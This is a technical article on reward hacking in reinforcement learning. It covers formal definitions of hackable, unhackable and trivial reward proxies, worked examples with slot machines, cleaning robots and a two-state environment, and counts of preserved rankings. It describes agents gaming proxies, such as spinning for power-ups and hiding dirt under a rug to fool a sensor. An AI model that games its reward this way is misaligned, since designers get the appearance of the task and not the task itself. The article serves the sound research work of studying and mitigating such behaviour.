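# Non-triviality requirements for reward proxies in reinforcement learning

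## Rewards as rankings of policies, and what makes one trivial

In reinforcement learning, a non-triviality requirement rules out reward functions under which every way of behaving earns the same reward. It appears in theorems about reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward while doing badly at the task its designers intended. For example, one agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the track.

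*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The true reward expresses what the designers want, and the proxy reward is what they train the agent on. The proxy is safe if no change in behaviour that raises it can lower the true reward. A proxy that gives the same reward whatever the agent does is safe by this definition, because no change in behaviour can raise it. But it gives the agent no guidance, so theorems about safe proxies have to exclude such rewards explicitly.

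### States, policies and value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (the situation it faces) and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the state is a sufficient summary of the past, since earlier history has no further influence.

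A reward function R assigns a number to each pair of a state s and an action a. Some rewards also depend on the next state, but averaging over the possible next states reduces them to this form. The rest of the model, including the transition probabilities and the distribution over starting states, is the environment. Skalse and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

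Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward of 1 on every step forever therefore adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks one action in a given state. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

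J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E stands for the average over the chance in the environment and in the policy's own choices.

### Value as reward times visits

One can organise the same sum by state and action instead of by time step. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s at step t, it collects γᵗ R(s, a). Every contribution from that pair carries the same factor R(s, a), and what multiplies it is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Skalse and colleagues call this number a visit count:

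F(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each policy has its own visit counts, and its value is a weighted sum of them over all state-action pairs:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

A slot machine with three levers, A, B and C, is a small example with one state and three actions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a policy pulls A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The discounted number of pulls is 10, of which 7 go to A, 3 to B and none to C. If the levers pay 3, 2 and 1, the policy's value is 7 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 27. Raising the payment for A by 1 raises the value by 7.

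Value is thus linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's value, and the value under the sum of two rewards is the sum of the two values. Value is not in general linear in the policy's action probabilities, because in an environment with several states, a choice made now affects which states the agent reaches later. It is, however, linear in the policy's visit counts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) calls these counts occupancy measures and describes the visit counts of all policies as filling a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Each reward is a linear function on that solid. It picks a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy's value depends only on how far along that direction its visit counts lie.

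### The policy ordering

Because each policy's value is a number, a reward function orders all policies, with ties between policies of equal value. The definitions of hacking below use only this policy ordering from the reward function.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to consider the whole ranking of policies, not only the top. In a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour. It does not distinguish walking straight into the fire from standing still at the start, although most designers would care about the difference. The paper also proves that some orderings of policies do not come from any Markov reward function. The lower ranks matter for safety because training often ends at a policy well short of the best. Skalse and colleagues therefore assume nothing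 about which policies training passes through, and ask only whether the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Many different rewards produce the same ordering. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards order all policies identically exactly when one can turn the first into the second by some combination of three operations:

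- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- potential shaping, which assigns a number (a potential) to each state and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one
- shifting reward among the possible next states in a way that leaves the expected reward of each state-action pair unchanged

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping.

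### Comparing two rewards

Fix an environment and a set Π of policies. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards R₁ and R₂ hackable if Π contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under either reward is never enough. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still uses this definition, restating it as the existence of a pair of policies in which the one that is strictly worse under the true reward ranks strictly higher under the proxy.

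The table gives this definition and the related ones, with examples from the slot machine. The policy set in these examples contains only three policies, each of which always pulls one lever. A triple such as (3, 2, 1) lists the payments for A, B and C, and the policies rank in order of payment.

| Term | Condition on the policy set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | R₁ and R₂ give the same ordering, ties included | (3, 2, 1) and (30, 20, 10) |
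| Trivial | All policies have the same value under R | (5, 5, 5) |
| Hackable | R₁ and R₂ rank some pair in strictly opposite ways | (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1), which disagree about A and B |
| Unhackable | No such pair exists | (3, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1) |
| Simplification | R₂ turns at least one strict ranking of R₁ into a tie, keeps all ties of R₁ and reverses nothing | (3, 1, 1) is a simplification of (3, 2, 1) |
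| Refinement | R₁ is a refinement of R₂ when R₂ is a simplification of R₁ | (3, 2, 1) is a refinement of (3, 1, 1) |

A simplification that ties every policy, such as (5, 5, 5) for (3, 2, 1), is trivial. Every simplification is unhackable with the reward it simplifies, but unhackability is a looser relation because it lets ties become strict rankings as well as strict rankings become ties. For example, (3, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1) are unhackable, although neither simplifies the other, since the first ties A with B and the second ties B with C. Skalse and colleagues show that this is because both simplify a common reward, here (3, 2, 1). Any strict ranking in one must agree with the common reward, and the other never reverses the common reward's rankings.

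These conclusions hold for three fixed policies but may not hold once we include policies that mix the levers. On the set of all policies, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are those that are equivalent and those in which at least one reward is trivial.

### Why a trivial proxy passes the test

A trivial proxy R₂ gives every policy the same value of J₂. Hackability requires two policies with J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so a trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to every true reward. This includes both a reward for curing patients and that same reward multiplied by −1.

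A trivial proxy is safe only vacuously. "Whenever the proxy rises, the true reward does not fall" holds because the proxy never rises. The guarantee does not cover changes of policy that leave the proxy the same, so an agent that trains on (5, 5, 5) could drift from lever A to lever C, the worst choice under a true reward of (3, 2, 1), without lowering its proxy reward. Every policy is optimal under a trivial reward, including disastrous ones. Non-trivial simplifications have a smaller version of the same gap. The proxy (3, 1, 1) gives the agent a reason to stay with A, but no reason to choose B over C.

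Any theorem about unhackable rewards must therefore require non-triviality, though the reason differs between theorems. Skalse and colleagues prove that two non-trivial, unhackable rewards must be equivalent on a sufficiently rich policy set. Without non-triviality this is false, and any constant reward paired with a reward that does rank policies is a counterexample. A theorem stating that an unhackable proxy exists would remain true without the requirement, but it would be worthless because a constant reward would always satisfy it. Equivalent rewards are the other easy case. An equivalent proxy is safe and fully informative, but to write one down the designer must already have the whole ordering right. Skalse and colleagues mainly ask whether any unhackable pairs exist besides the trivial and equivalent ones.

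Unhackability is symmetric in the two rewards, because exchanging π and π′ in the definition swaps their roles. Designers, however, fear a policy with a high proxy value and a low true value much more than the opposite. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They note that complex policies with low proxy value and high true value are not much of a concern, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They considered counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy rises, but this is equivalent to the original definition, because any two policies on which the rewards disagree form such a sequence when ordered from lower to higher proxy value.

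Unhackability is not transitive. The constant reward is unhackable with every reward, so if unhackability were transitive, no pair of rewards would be hackable. Transitivity also fails among non-trivial rewards. On the three slot-machine policies, (3, 1, 1) is unhackable with both (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), yet those two rank B and C in opposite orders. So even if a designer shows that a new proxy is unhackable with an old one, and the old one with the true reward, the new proxy may still conflict with the true reward.

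### Where triviality comes from

Whether a reward is trivial depends on the reward, the environment and the policy set. By the formula for value, the difference in value between two policies is the sum, over all states and actions, of the difference in their visit counts times the reward. The reward is trivial exactly when this sum is zero for every pair of policies in the set.

A constant reward is trivial in every environment because it gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues note that the discounted visit counts of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent takes exactly one action at each step. A reward of c everywhere therefore gives every policy the value c/(1 − γ), or 10c when γ = 0.9. This holds only if the process never stops. If an episode can end and the agent collects nothing afterwards, a reward of 1 per step favours policies that prolong the episode.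 Such a reward is not constant once the model includes the final state, where the reward is 0. Some shaping rewards are also trivial even though they vary from step to step, so the description of the trivial case as a "constant" reward in Skalse and colleagues' abstract is too narrow.

Triviality can also come from the environment. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next, as when a robot gets a point for each sunny day. Every policy then spends the same discounted time in each state. Policies can differ in which actions they take there, but all actions in a state give the same reward, so every policy has the same total discounted reward.

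The same reward function can be trivial in one environment and non-trivial in another. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the 2022 definitions from rewards to models of the environment, gives an example with three states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for being in one particular state. If both actions have identical transition probabilities, every policy has a value of about 2.97, so the reward is trivial. If action a₀ instead steers towards the rewarding state and a₁ steers away from it, always taking a₀ earns about 5.70 and always taking a₁ earns about 1.23.

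A reward can be trivial because the policies in the set don't differ on anything it measures. On the slot machine, the reward (1, 1, 0) separates policies that pull C from those that don't. If the set contains only policies that never pull C, they all get the same reward, while a true reward of (3, 2, 1) still ranks A above B. Something similar happens when a reward is nonzero only in a state that no policy in the set reaches. In the extreme case, every reward is trivial. Skalse and colleagues point out that this happens when policies differ only in what they would do in states they never visit, because their visit counts are then the same.

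Even a set of differing policies can be too small to allow an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. With two policies, a reward can rank either one higher or tie them, so a proxy that does not reverse the true ranking must either match it or tie the two. Skalse and colleagues stated in 2022 that every finite policy set with at least two different sets of visit counts allows a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat, so a proxy that ties two policies the true reward ranks strictly must tie them all.

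## A cleaning robot: how much ranking each simplified reward keeps

Skalse and colleagues illustrate safe and unsafe proxies with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It can clean or leave each room, so it has eight deterministic policies. Each room has a reward of zero or more, and a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. A triple such as [1, 2, 3] lists the rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. With these rewards, cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 1 + 3 = 4. Discounting plays no role because the robot makes a single choice among the eight policies.

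In this house, a proxy is hackable exactly when one set of rooms is worth strictly more than another under the true reward and strictly less under the proxy. The eight policies form 28 pairs, but the true reward and the proxy can rank only nine of these in opposite orders. In the other 19, one policy cleans every room that the other cleans and at least one more. Since no room has a negative reward, the larger set is never worth less. A room that both policies clean adds the same amount to each side, so the nine pairs reduce to six comparisons. Three compare one room with another, and three compare one room with the other two combined.

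### Leaving rooms out

A designer can simplify a reward by omitting some of the things that earn it. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], which rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This pair is unhackable because two rooms are always worth more than one under the true reward, and the proxy never ranks one room above two. The proxy comes closest to doing so when the attic is compared with the bedroom and kitchen together, but it gives 1 to each side. Comparisons between single rooms cannot produce a reversal either, because all single rooms tie under the true reward.

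If the designer asks only for the attic, with a proxy of [1, 0, 0], the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which reverses their true order. Cleaning the attic earns 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. A robot that switches from those two rooms to the attic therefore raises its proxy reward and lowers its true reward.

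The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe, but it is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because a simplification must keep existing ties. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen tie under the true reward, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the kitchen. (Both rewards are simplifications of their sum, [2, 2, 1].) The broken tie does no harm here, since a robot that cleans the attic instead of the kitchen does equally well. Broken ties can do harm when training language models. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers, give different scores to equally good answers. In its experiments, merging the scores into a few discrete levels led to less reward hacking and better policies.

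Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a proxy can omit details that together matter less than any one of the details that remain, but this rule can fail. If the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [2, 3, 4] and the proxy is [0, 3, 4], the omitted attic is worth less than either of the other rooms. But the attic and bedroom together are worth 5, more than the kitchen's 4, while the proxy gives them only 3 and so ranks the kitchen higher.

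A correct rule follows from the definitions, though the paper does not state it. For a proxy that keeps the true rewards of some rooms and sets the others to zero, the rule uses the smallest gap between two different proxy values across all policies.

- If the omitted rooms are together worth less than this gap, the proxy is a simplification.
- If they are worth exactly as much, the proxy is unhackable but breaks a tie, as [1, 1, 0] does.
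- If they are worth more, the proxy is hackable, because the robot can gain the smallest gap in proxy reward while giving up all the omitted rooms.

For [0, 3, 4] the proxy values are 0, 3, 4 and 7. The smallest gap is 1, which is less than the attic's value of 2. The rule is very strict in larger houses. If the proxy keeps ten rooms and every combination of them has a different value, it has 1,024 possible values from zero to the total. The smallest gap is at most 1/1,023 of the total, so the omitted rooms together can be worth no more than about 0.1% of the rooms kept. A proxy that omits every room has no gaps, so the rule doesn't limit what it can omit.

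In this house, cleaning the attic takes no resources away from the kitchen. Omissions do more damage when the things people care about compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case for proxies that rise with every attribute they include but leave out at least one. If optimisation of such a proxy converges to a state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the agent gains by moving resources away from it. Under a trivial proxy, the agent would have no reason to move them.

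### Ignoring differences between rooms

A designer can also include every room in the reward but overlook how much the rooms differ in value. Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1], so that only the number of clean rooms counts. If the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy is unhackable. The two rewards could only rank outcomes in opposite orders when comparing the kitchen alone with the attic and bedroom together, and here both rank the pair higher, since it is worth 2.5 and the kitchen is worth 2. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together, so the proxy is hackable.

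The proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe if the true kitchen reward is below 2.5 and unsafe if it is above, so the designer cannot tell from the proxy alone whether it is safe. When the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy is safe and is also a simplification, because the eight policies all have different true values and leave no ties for the proxy to break.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt make similar distinctions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Overlooked detail corresponds to their misweighting, where the proxy and the true reward include the same goals but weight them differently. Omitted rooms are close to their errors of scope, where the proxy measures a goal over only part of the domain. Their third type, where the proxy captures a concept by different means, has no counterpart in the robot example. They trained agents on nine misspecified proxies of these types, and the true reward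 fell in five cases. Including every goal does not guarantee a good proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that include every attribute people care about, and gives conditions under which catastrophic proxies still exist.

### Flattening a cube of policies

Counting pairs of policies measures how much of the true ordering a proxy keeps. The counts below are new calculations using Skalse and colleagues' definitions. With a true reward of [1, 2, 4], the eight policies earn 0, 1, 2, ..., 7, so the true reward ranks all 28 pairs strictly.

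The proxy [0, 1, 2] ignores the attic and keeps the rewards for the other two rooms in proportion. Its value for any policy is half the true value, rounded down, so it can tie two policies but cannot reverse their order. It ties the four pairs that differ only in the attic and keeps the ranking of the other 24. The proxy [0, 0, 1] rewards only the kitchen. It ties the four policies that clean the kitchen with one another, and likewise the four that don't, which makes 12 ties and leaves 16 ranked pairs. The proxy [0, 0, 0] ties every pair, so it is the trivial simplification, and the other two are non-trivial.

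Skalse and colleagues picture the policies as the corners of a cube, with one direction for each room. Setting the attic's reward to zero flattens the cube into a square, as each corner merges with its neighbour in the attic direction. Setting the bedroom's reward to zero as well flattens the square into a line, and setting the kitchen's to zero shrinks the line to a point. The designer can't merge just one pair of neighbours. If cleaning the attic adds no reward when the other two rooms are clean, the attic's reward must be zero, so cleaning it also adds nothing for the other three combinations of those rooms.

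Another simplified reward, [1, 1, 1], ignores differences between rooms and counts only how many the robot cleans. It gives the cube's eight corners just four values, from zero to three. The three corners where the robot cleans one room are tied, as are the three where it cleans two, which makes six tied pairs in all.

The table compares these cases and adds two more proxies for [1, 2, 4]. The three middle columns cover only the pairs that the true reward ranks strictly. There are 22 such pairs for [1, 1, 1] and 28 for the others. The last column gives the largest amount of true reward that the robot can lose by changing its policy without lowering its proxy reward.

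| True reward | Proxy | Same order | Tied by proxy | Reversed | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | 11 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | 22 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | 21 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 4] | [1, 2, 3] | 27 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 4] | [0, 1, 2] | 24 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 4] | [0, 0, 1] | 16 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
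| [1, 2, 4] | [0, 0, 0] | 0 | 28 | 0 | 7 |
| [1, 2, 4] | [1, 2, 0] | 18 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Non-triviality only requires a proxy to rank at least one pair of policies strictly, so [0, 0, 1] and [1, 2, 3] both qualify, although the first loses 12 rankings and the second loses one. A non-trivial proxy can still be hackable, as [1, 0, 0] is with [1, 1, 1]. A hackable proxy can also be more useful than an unhackable one. The trivial proxy is unhackable but lets the robot lose all 7 units of true reward, whereas the hackable proxy [1, 2, 0] limits the loss to 4. The unhackable non-trivial cases depend on the robot never randomising, since otherwise only equivalent and trivial proxies are unhackable.

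The proxy [1, 2, 3] illustrates why a safe proxy may be of little use to a designer. It differs from the true reward only in ranking the kitchen equal to the attic and bedroom combined, so specifying it takes almost as much knowledge as specifying the true reward. In a later summary of the 2022 paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse notes that safe proxies exist on finite policy sets essentially because a small change to the true reward can produce one. He considers the result unlikely to help much in practice.

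Coarser simplifications can still guide the robot. Skalse and colleagues compare simplification with quantilisation, a method that picks at random from the top few per cent of policies. A robot that maximises [0, 0, 1] and breaks ties at random picks from the top four policies and earns an average true reward of 5.5. It averages 6.5 with [0, 1, 2], which narrows the choice to the top two policies, and 3.5 with the trivial proxy, which leaves all eight.

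### What the count measures and misses

The count should include only pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the true reward. Both [0, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 0] rank 24 pairs strictly, but [1, 2, 0] gets six of them wrong. Even this count makes coarse proxies look good. In a ten-room house with true rewards of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, a proxy that rewards only the most valuable room ranks 262,144 of the 523,776 pairs correctly, just over half, although it sorts the 1,024 policies into only two groups.

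Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such counts into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares the ranking from a reward function with a person's ranking of examples of behaviour:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in opposite orders, X the number tied only by the reward function and Y the number tied only by the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If we use the true reward in place of the person, the hackable proxy [1, 1, 1] scores 0.81 against [1, 1.5, 3], while the safe proxy [0, 0, 1] scores 0.76 against [1, 2, 4], because one reversal lowers the score less than many ties do. For a trivial proxy, P, Q and Y are all zero and the formula gives 0/0, so anyone who uses the score has to treat trivial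 rewards separately.

The score can still help designers. In an experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues had another 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on these rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the score, and in 20% if not. Both groups were small, and a higher score does not always mean better training. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) reports that learned rewards with a higher rank correlation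 with the true reward did not necessarily produce better policies.

Counting reversed pairs ignores how much their true values differ. If the true reward for the kitchen rises from 3 to 300, the proxy [1, 1, 1] still reverses one pair, but a robot that moves from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom now loses 297.5 units of true reward instead of 0.5. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true values differ by less than some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a similar tolerance for errors in a model of the environment, but requires the difference to exceed ε in both the model and the true environment.

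The numerical distance between two reward functions does not determine how similarly they rank policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards far apart can rank all policies identically, as [1, 2, 4] and [100, 200, 400] do, while rewards close together can rank them in opposite ways. It proposes distances that bound how much true reward an agent could lose by optimising the proxy.

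A count also gives every pair of policies the same weight, although training may never reach most of them. If the robot only has time for one room, [1, 0, 0] is safe with [1, 1, 1], because the robot can no longer clean both the bedroom and the kitchen. Muslimani and colleagues warn that examples from a narrow range of behaviour can hide disagreements elsewhere, and recommend a varied sample. Reward models for language models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that they rank correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cautions that accuracy may be misleading if the test answers differ from those that the language model produces during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this with experiments in which accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the gains from training much less well than accuracy on examples from the training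 set did.

Another simulated cleaning robot shows how much true reward can depend on the ranking of a single pair of policies. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) placed a robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy counts the cells where a sensor detects no dirt, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hides dirt ended with an average proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. An honest policy ended with 23.9 and 3.6. The two policies differ by only 0.1 in proxy reward but by almost the full range of the true reward.

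Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy in one fixed layout, with a shaping reward to speed up learning. The network ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. Random exploration easily finds hiding because it takes one action, while honest cleaning takes a long chain of moves. For a second network, Osei added demonstrations of honest cleaning and a penalty for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it. This network also reached a proxy reward of 23, but it delivered two units of dirt to the bin.

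## Two states and four policies: which ties force all policies to tie

In the cleaning robot's house, a designer could set one room's reward to zero and keep a useful ranking of the other rooms. In some environments, though, tying some of the policies can force all of them to tie. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states and four deterministic policies. A reward can tie any two of the policies and still rank the others, but a reward that ties three of them ties all four, which makes it trivial. The example also shows a mistake in how the paper counts dimensions, which affects two of its theorems about finite policy sets.

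### The environment and its visit counts

The environment has states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The agent starts in each state with probability 0.5, the process never stops, and the discount factor is 0.5. For each policy, the discounted visit counts therefore add up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

A deterministic policy picks one action for state 0 and one for state 1. The paper labels each policy by these two choices, so policy 01 takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. The table adds a name for each policy and its visit counts, which the paper does not list.

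| Policy | Behaviour | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, action 0 | State 1, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-0 (00) | always goes to state 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay (01) | remains where it starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch (10) | changes state at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All-1 (11) | always goes to state 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

For All-0, the first step contributes 0.5 to each state. From the second step on, the agent is always in state 0, which adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. State 0 therefore gets 1.5 and state 1 gets 0.5.

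Skalse and colleagues wrote software that takes an environment and a set of policies, and lists every policy ordering that some reward produces, along with its simplifications. Of the 24 strict orderings of four policies, the software found 12 that a reward can produce. In each of the 12, a designer can tie exactly two of the six pairs of policies without making the reward trivial. Tying three policies always ties the fourth.

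The paper reports these findings as the output of a computation. The derivation that follows is a new calculation from the visit counts.

### One equation links the four values

For each state, a policy's visit counts must add up to the probability of starting there plus 0.5 times the discounted number of times the agent chooses to go there. These two equations leave only two of the four counts free. Karwowski and colleagues give the general result that the visit counts of all policies lie in a flat space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Here that is 2 × 1 = 2, so the four policies are points in a plane.

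The two counts for changing state can serve as coordinates. If the first coordinate counts moves from state 1 to state 0, and the second counts moves from 0 to 1, the policies sit at these points:

- Stay at (0, 0)
- All-0 at (0.5, 0)
- All-1 at (0, 0.5)
- Switch at (1, 1)

They form a kite, with Stay and Switch at opposite corners.

A reward also reduces to two numbers as far as its ranking goes. Let p be the agent's gain from moving from state 1 to state 0 and remaining there, compared with remaining in state 1. Let q be the gain from the opposite move. In terms of the original reward,

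p = R(0, 0) + R(1, 0) − 2R(1, 1)

q = R(1, 1) + R(0, 1) − 2R(0, 0)

The value of any policy is the value of Stay, plus p times its first coordinate, plus q times its second:

J(All-0) = J(Stay) + p/2

J(All-1) = J(Stay) + q/2

J(Switch) = J(Stay) + p + q

Switch makes each move twice as often as All-0 or All-1 does, after discounting, so it gets twice the gain from each. Eliminating p and q leaves one equation that holds for every reward:

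J(Switch) = 2J(All-0) + 2J(All-1) − 3J(Stay)

A designer can thus choose the values of three policies freely, but the fourth value follows from them.

Skalse and colleagues use the reward [0 3; 2 1] as an example. The first pair lists the rewards for actions 0 and 1 in state 0, and the second pair lists those in state 1. All-0 earns 0.5 × 2 = 1, Stay earns 1 × 1 = 1, All-1 earns 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 3, and Switch earns 3 + 2 = 5. The equation gives the same value for Switch, since 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 5. For this reward p = 0 and q = 4, so it ranks the policies the same way as [0 4; 0 0], which rewards only the move from state 0 to state 1. All-0 and Stay tie because neither makes that move.

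The equation also rules out half of the strict orders. If All-0 and All-1 are both better than Stay, then p and q are both positive, and Switch must be the best policy because p + q exceeds both p/2 and q/2. Eight of the 24 orders put Stay below both All-0 and All-1, but only two of these put Switch first. By the same reasoning, if Stay is better than both, Switch must be the worst, which again allows two orders out of eight. In the remaining eight orders, Stay lies between All-0 and All-1, so p and q have opposite signs. Switch can then take any place in the ranking, depending on the sizes of p and q, so all eight orders are possible. The total is 2 + 2 + 8 = 12.

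Abel and colleagues had already proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, and the two-state environment shows how common such gaps can be. For example, no Markov reward there can make Stay tie with Switch, All-0 tie with All-1, and the first pair rank above the second. If Stay and Switch both had value x, and All-0 and All-1 both had value y, the equation would give x = 4y − 3x, and so x = y. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an ordering with the same pattern to show that Markov rewards are less expressive than some other ways of stating a goal. Reward machines, whose rewards depend on a limited memory of the past, can produce that ordering.

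### Turning the reward through a full circle

We can also use the kite to see the result and explain the ties. Suppose we draw the reward as an arrow from the origin to (p, q). If we slide a line perpendicular to the arrow across the plane in the arrow's direction, it meets the policies in order from worst to best. Two policies tie when the line meets them at the same time, which happens when the arrow is perpendicular to the segment joining them.

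As the arrow makes half a turn, each pair of points swaps places exactly once. Geometers have studied this construction since the nineteenth century, and *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations* (Padrol and Philippe, 2021) describes this basic property. The lines joining the kite's six pairs of corners all have different slopes (0, 1/2, 1, 2, −1 and vertical), so the six swaps happen one at a time. Half a turn therefore passes through six strict orders, and the second half passes through the reverses of those six, which makes 12.

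Each strict order holds for a range of directions between two successive swaps. At each end of the range, two neighbouring policies tie and the rest stay in order. The software found these two ties. The third pair of neighbours in the ranking can tie only after the direction passes a swap that reverses another pair.

The table lists the six orders in which All-0 is worse than All-1, in the sequence they occur as the arrow turns anticlockwise. The other six are their reverses. Using the example values of p and q as the rewards in [0 q; p 0] produces the corresponding order.

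| Order, worst to best | Example p, q | Possible ties | Neighbours that cannot tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, All-0, All-1, Switch | 1, 2 | All-0 with All-1; Stay with All-0 | All-1 and Switch |
| All-0, Stay, All-1, Switch | −1, 4 | Stay with All-0; All-1 with Switch | Stay and All-1 |
| All-0, Stay, Switch, All-1 | −2, 3 | All-1 with Switch; Stay with Switch | All-0 and Stay |
| All-0, Switch, Stay, All-1 | −3, 2 | Stay with Switch; All-0 with Switch | Stay and All-1 |
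| Switch, All-0, Stay, All-1 | −4, 1 | All-0 with Switch; Stay with All-1 | All-0 and Stay |
| Switch, All-0, All-1, Stay | −2, −1 | Stay with All-1; All-0 with All-1 | Switch and All-0 |

Three policies can tie under a non-trivial reward only if their points lie on one line. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the visit counts of deterministic policies are corners of the solid of all visit counts. A corner never lies between two other points of the solid, so no three corners lie on one line. A reward that ties three corners of the kite must therefore be an arrow of zero length, which ties the fourth too. Padrol and Philippe call the corresponding ordering the trivial sweep. The same argument works for any environment with two states and two actions, provided the three policies have different visit counts.

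If ties are allowed, four policies have 75 possible rankings. Rewards in this environment produce 25 of them: the 12 strict orders, 12 orders with a single tied pair, and the trivial one, in which all four policies tie. A simplified reward thus strictly orders either five of the six pairs of policies or none.

The number 12 does not depend much on the details of the environment. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the ways an art judge can rank paintings by weighted averages of their attributes. For four paintings with two attributes each, Cover's formula gives 12. The formula assumes that no three points lie on a line, but it also requires that no two of the lines connecting the points are parallel. A square has parallel opposite sides, so some swaps happen in pairs and only eight strict orders are possible.

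The two-state environment becomes this case when the discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Switch then makes each move 0.5 times instead of once, and the kite becomes a square. Tying All-0 with Stay also ties Switch with All-1, just as ignoring the attic tied every pair of cleaning policies that differed only in the attic. With any discount factor above 0, the slopes differ and the count returns to 12.

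### From a strict order to its two simplifications

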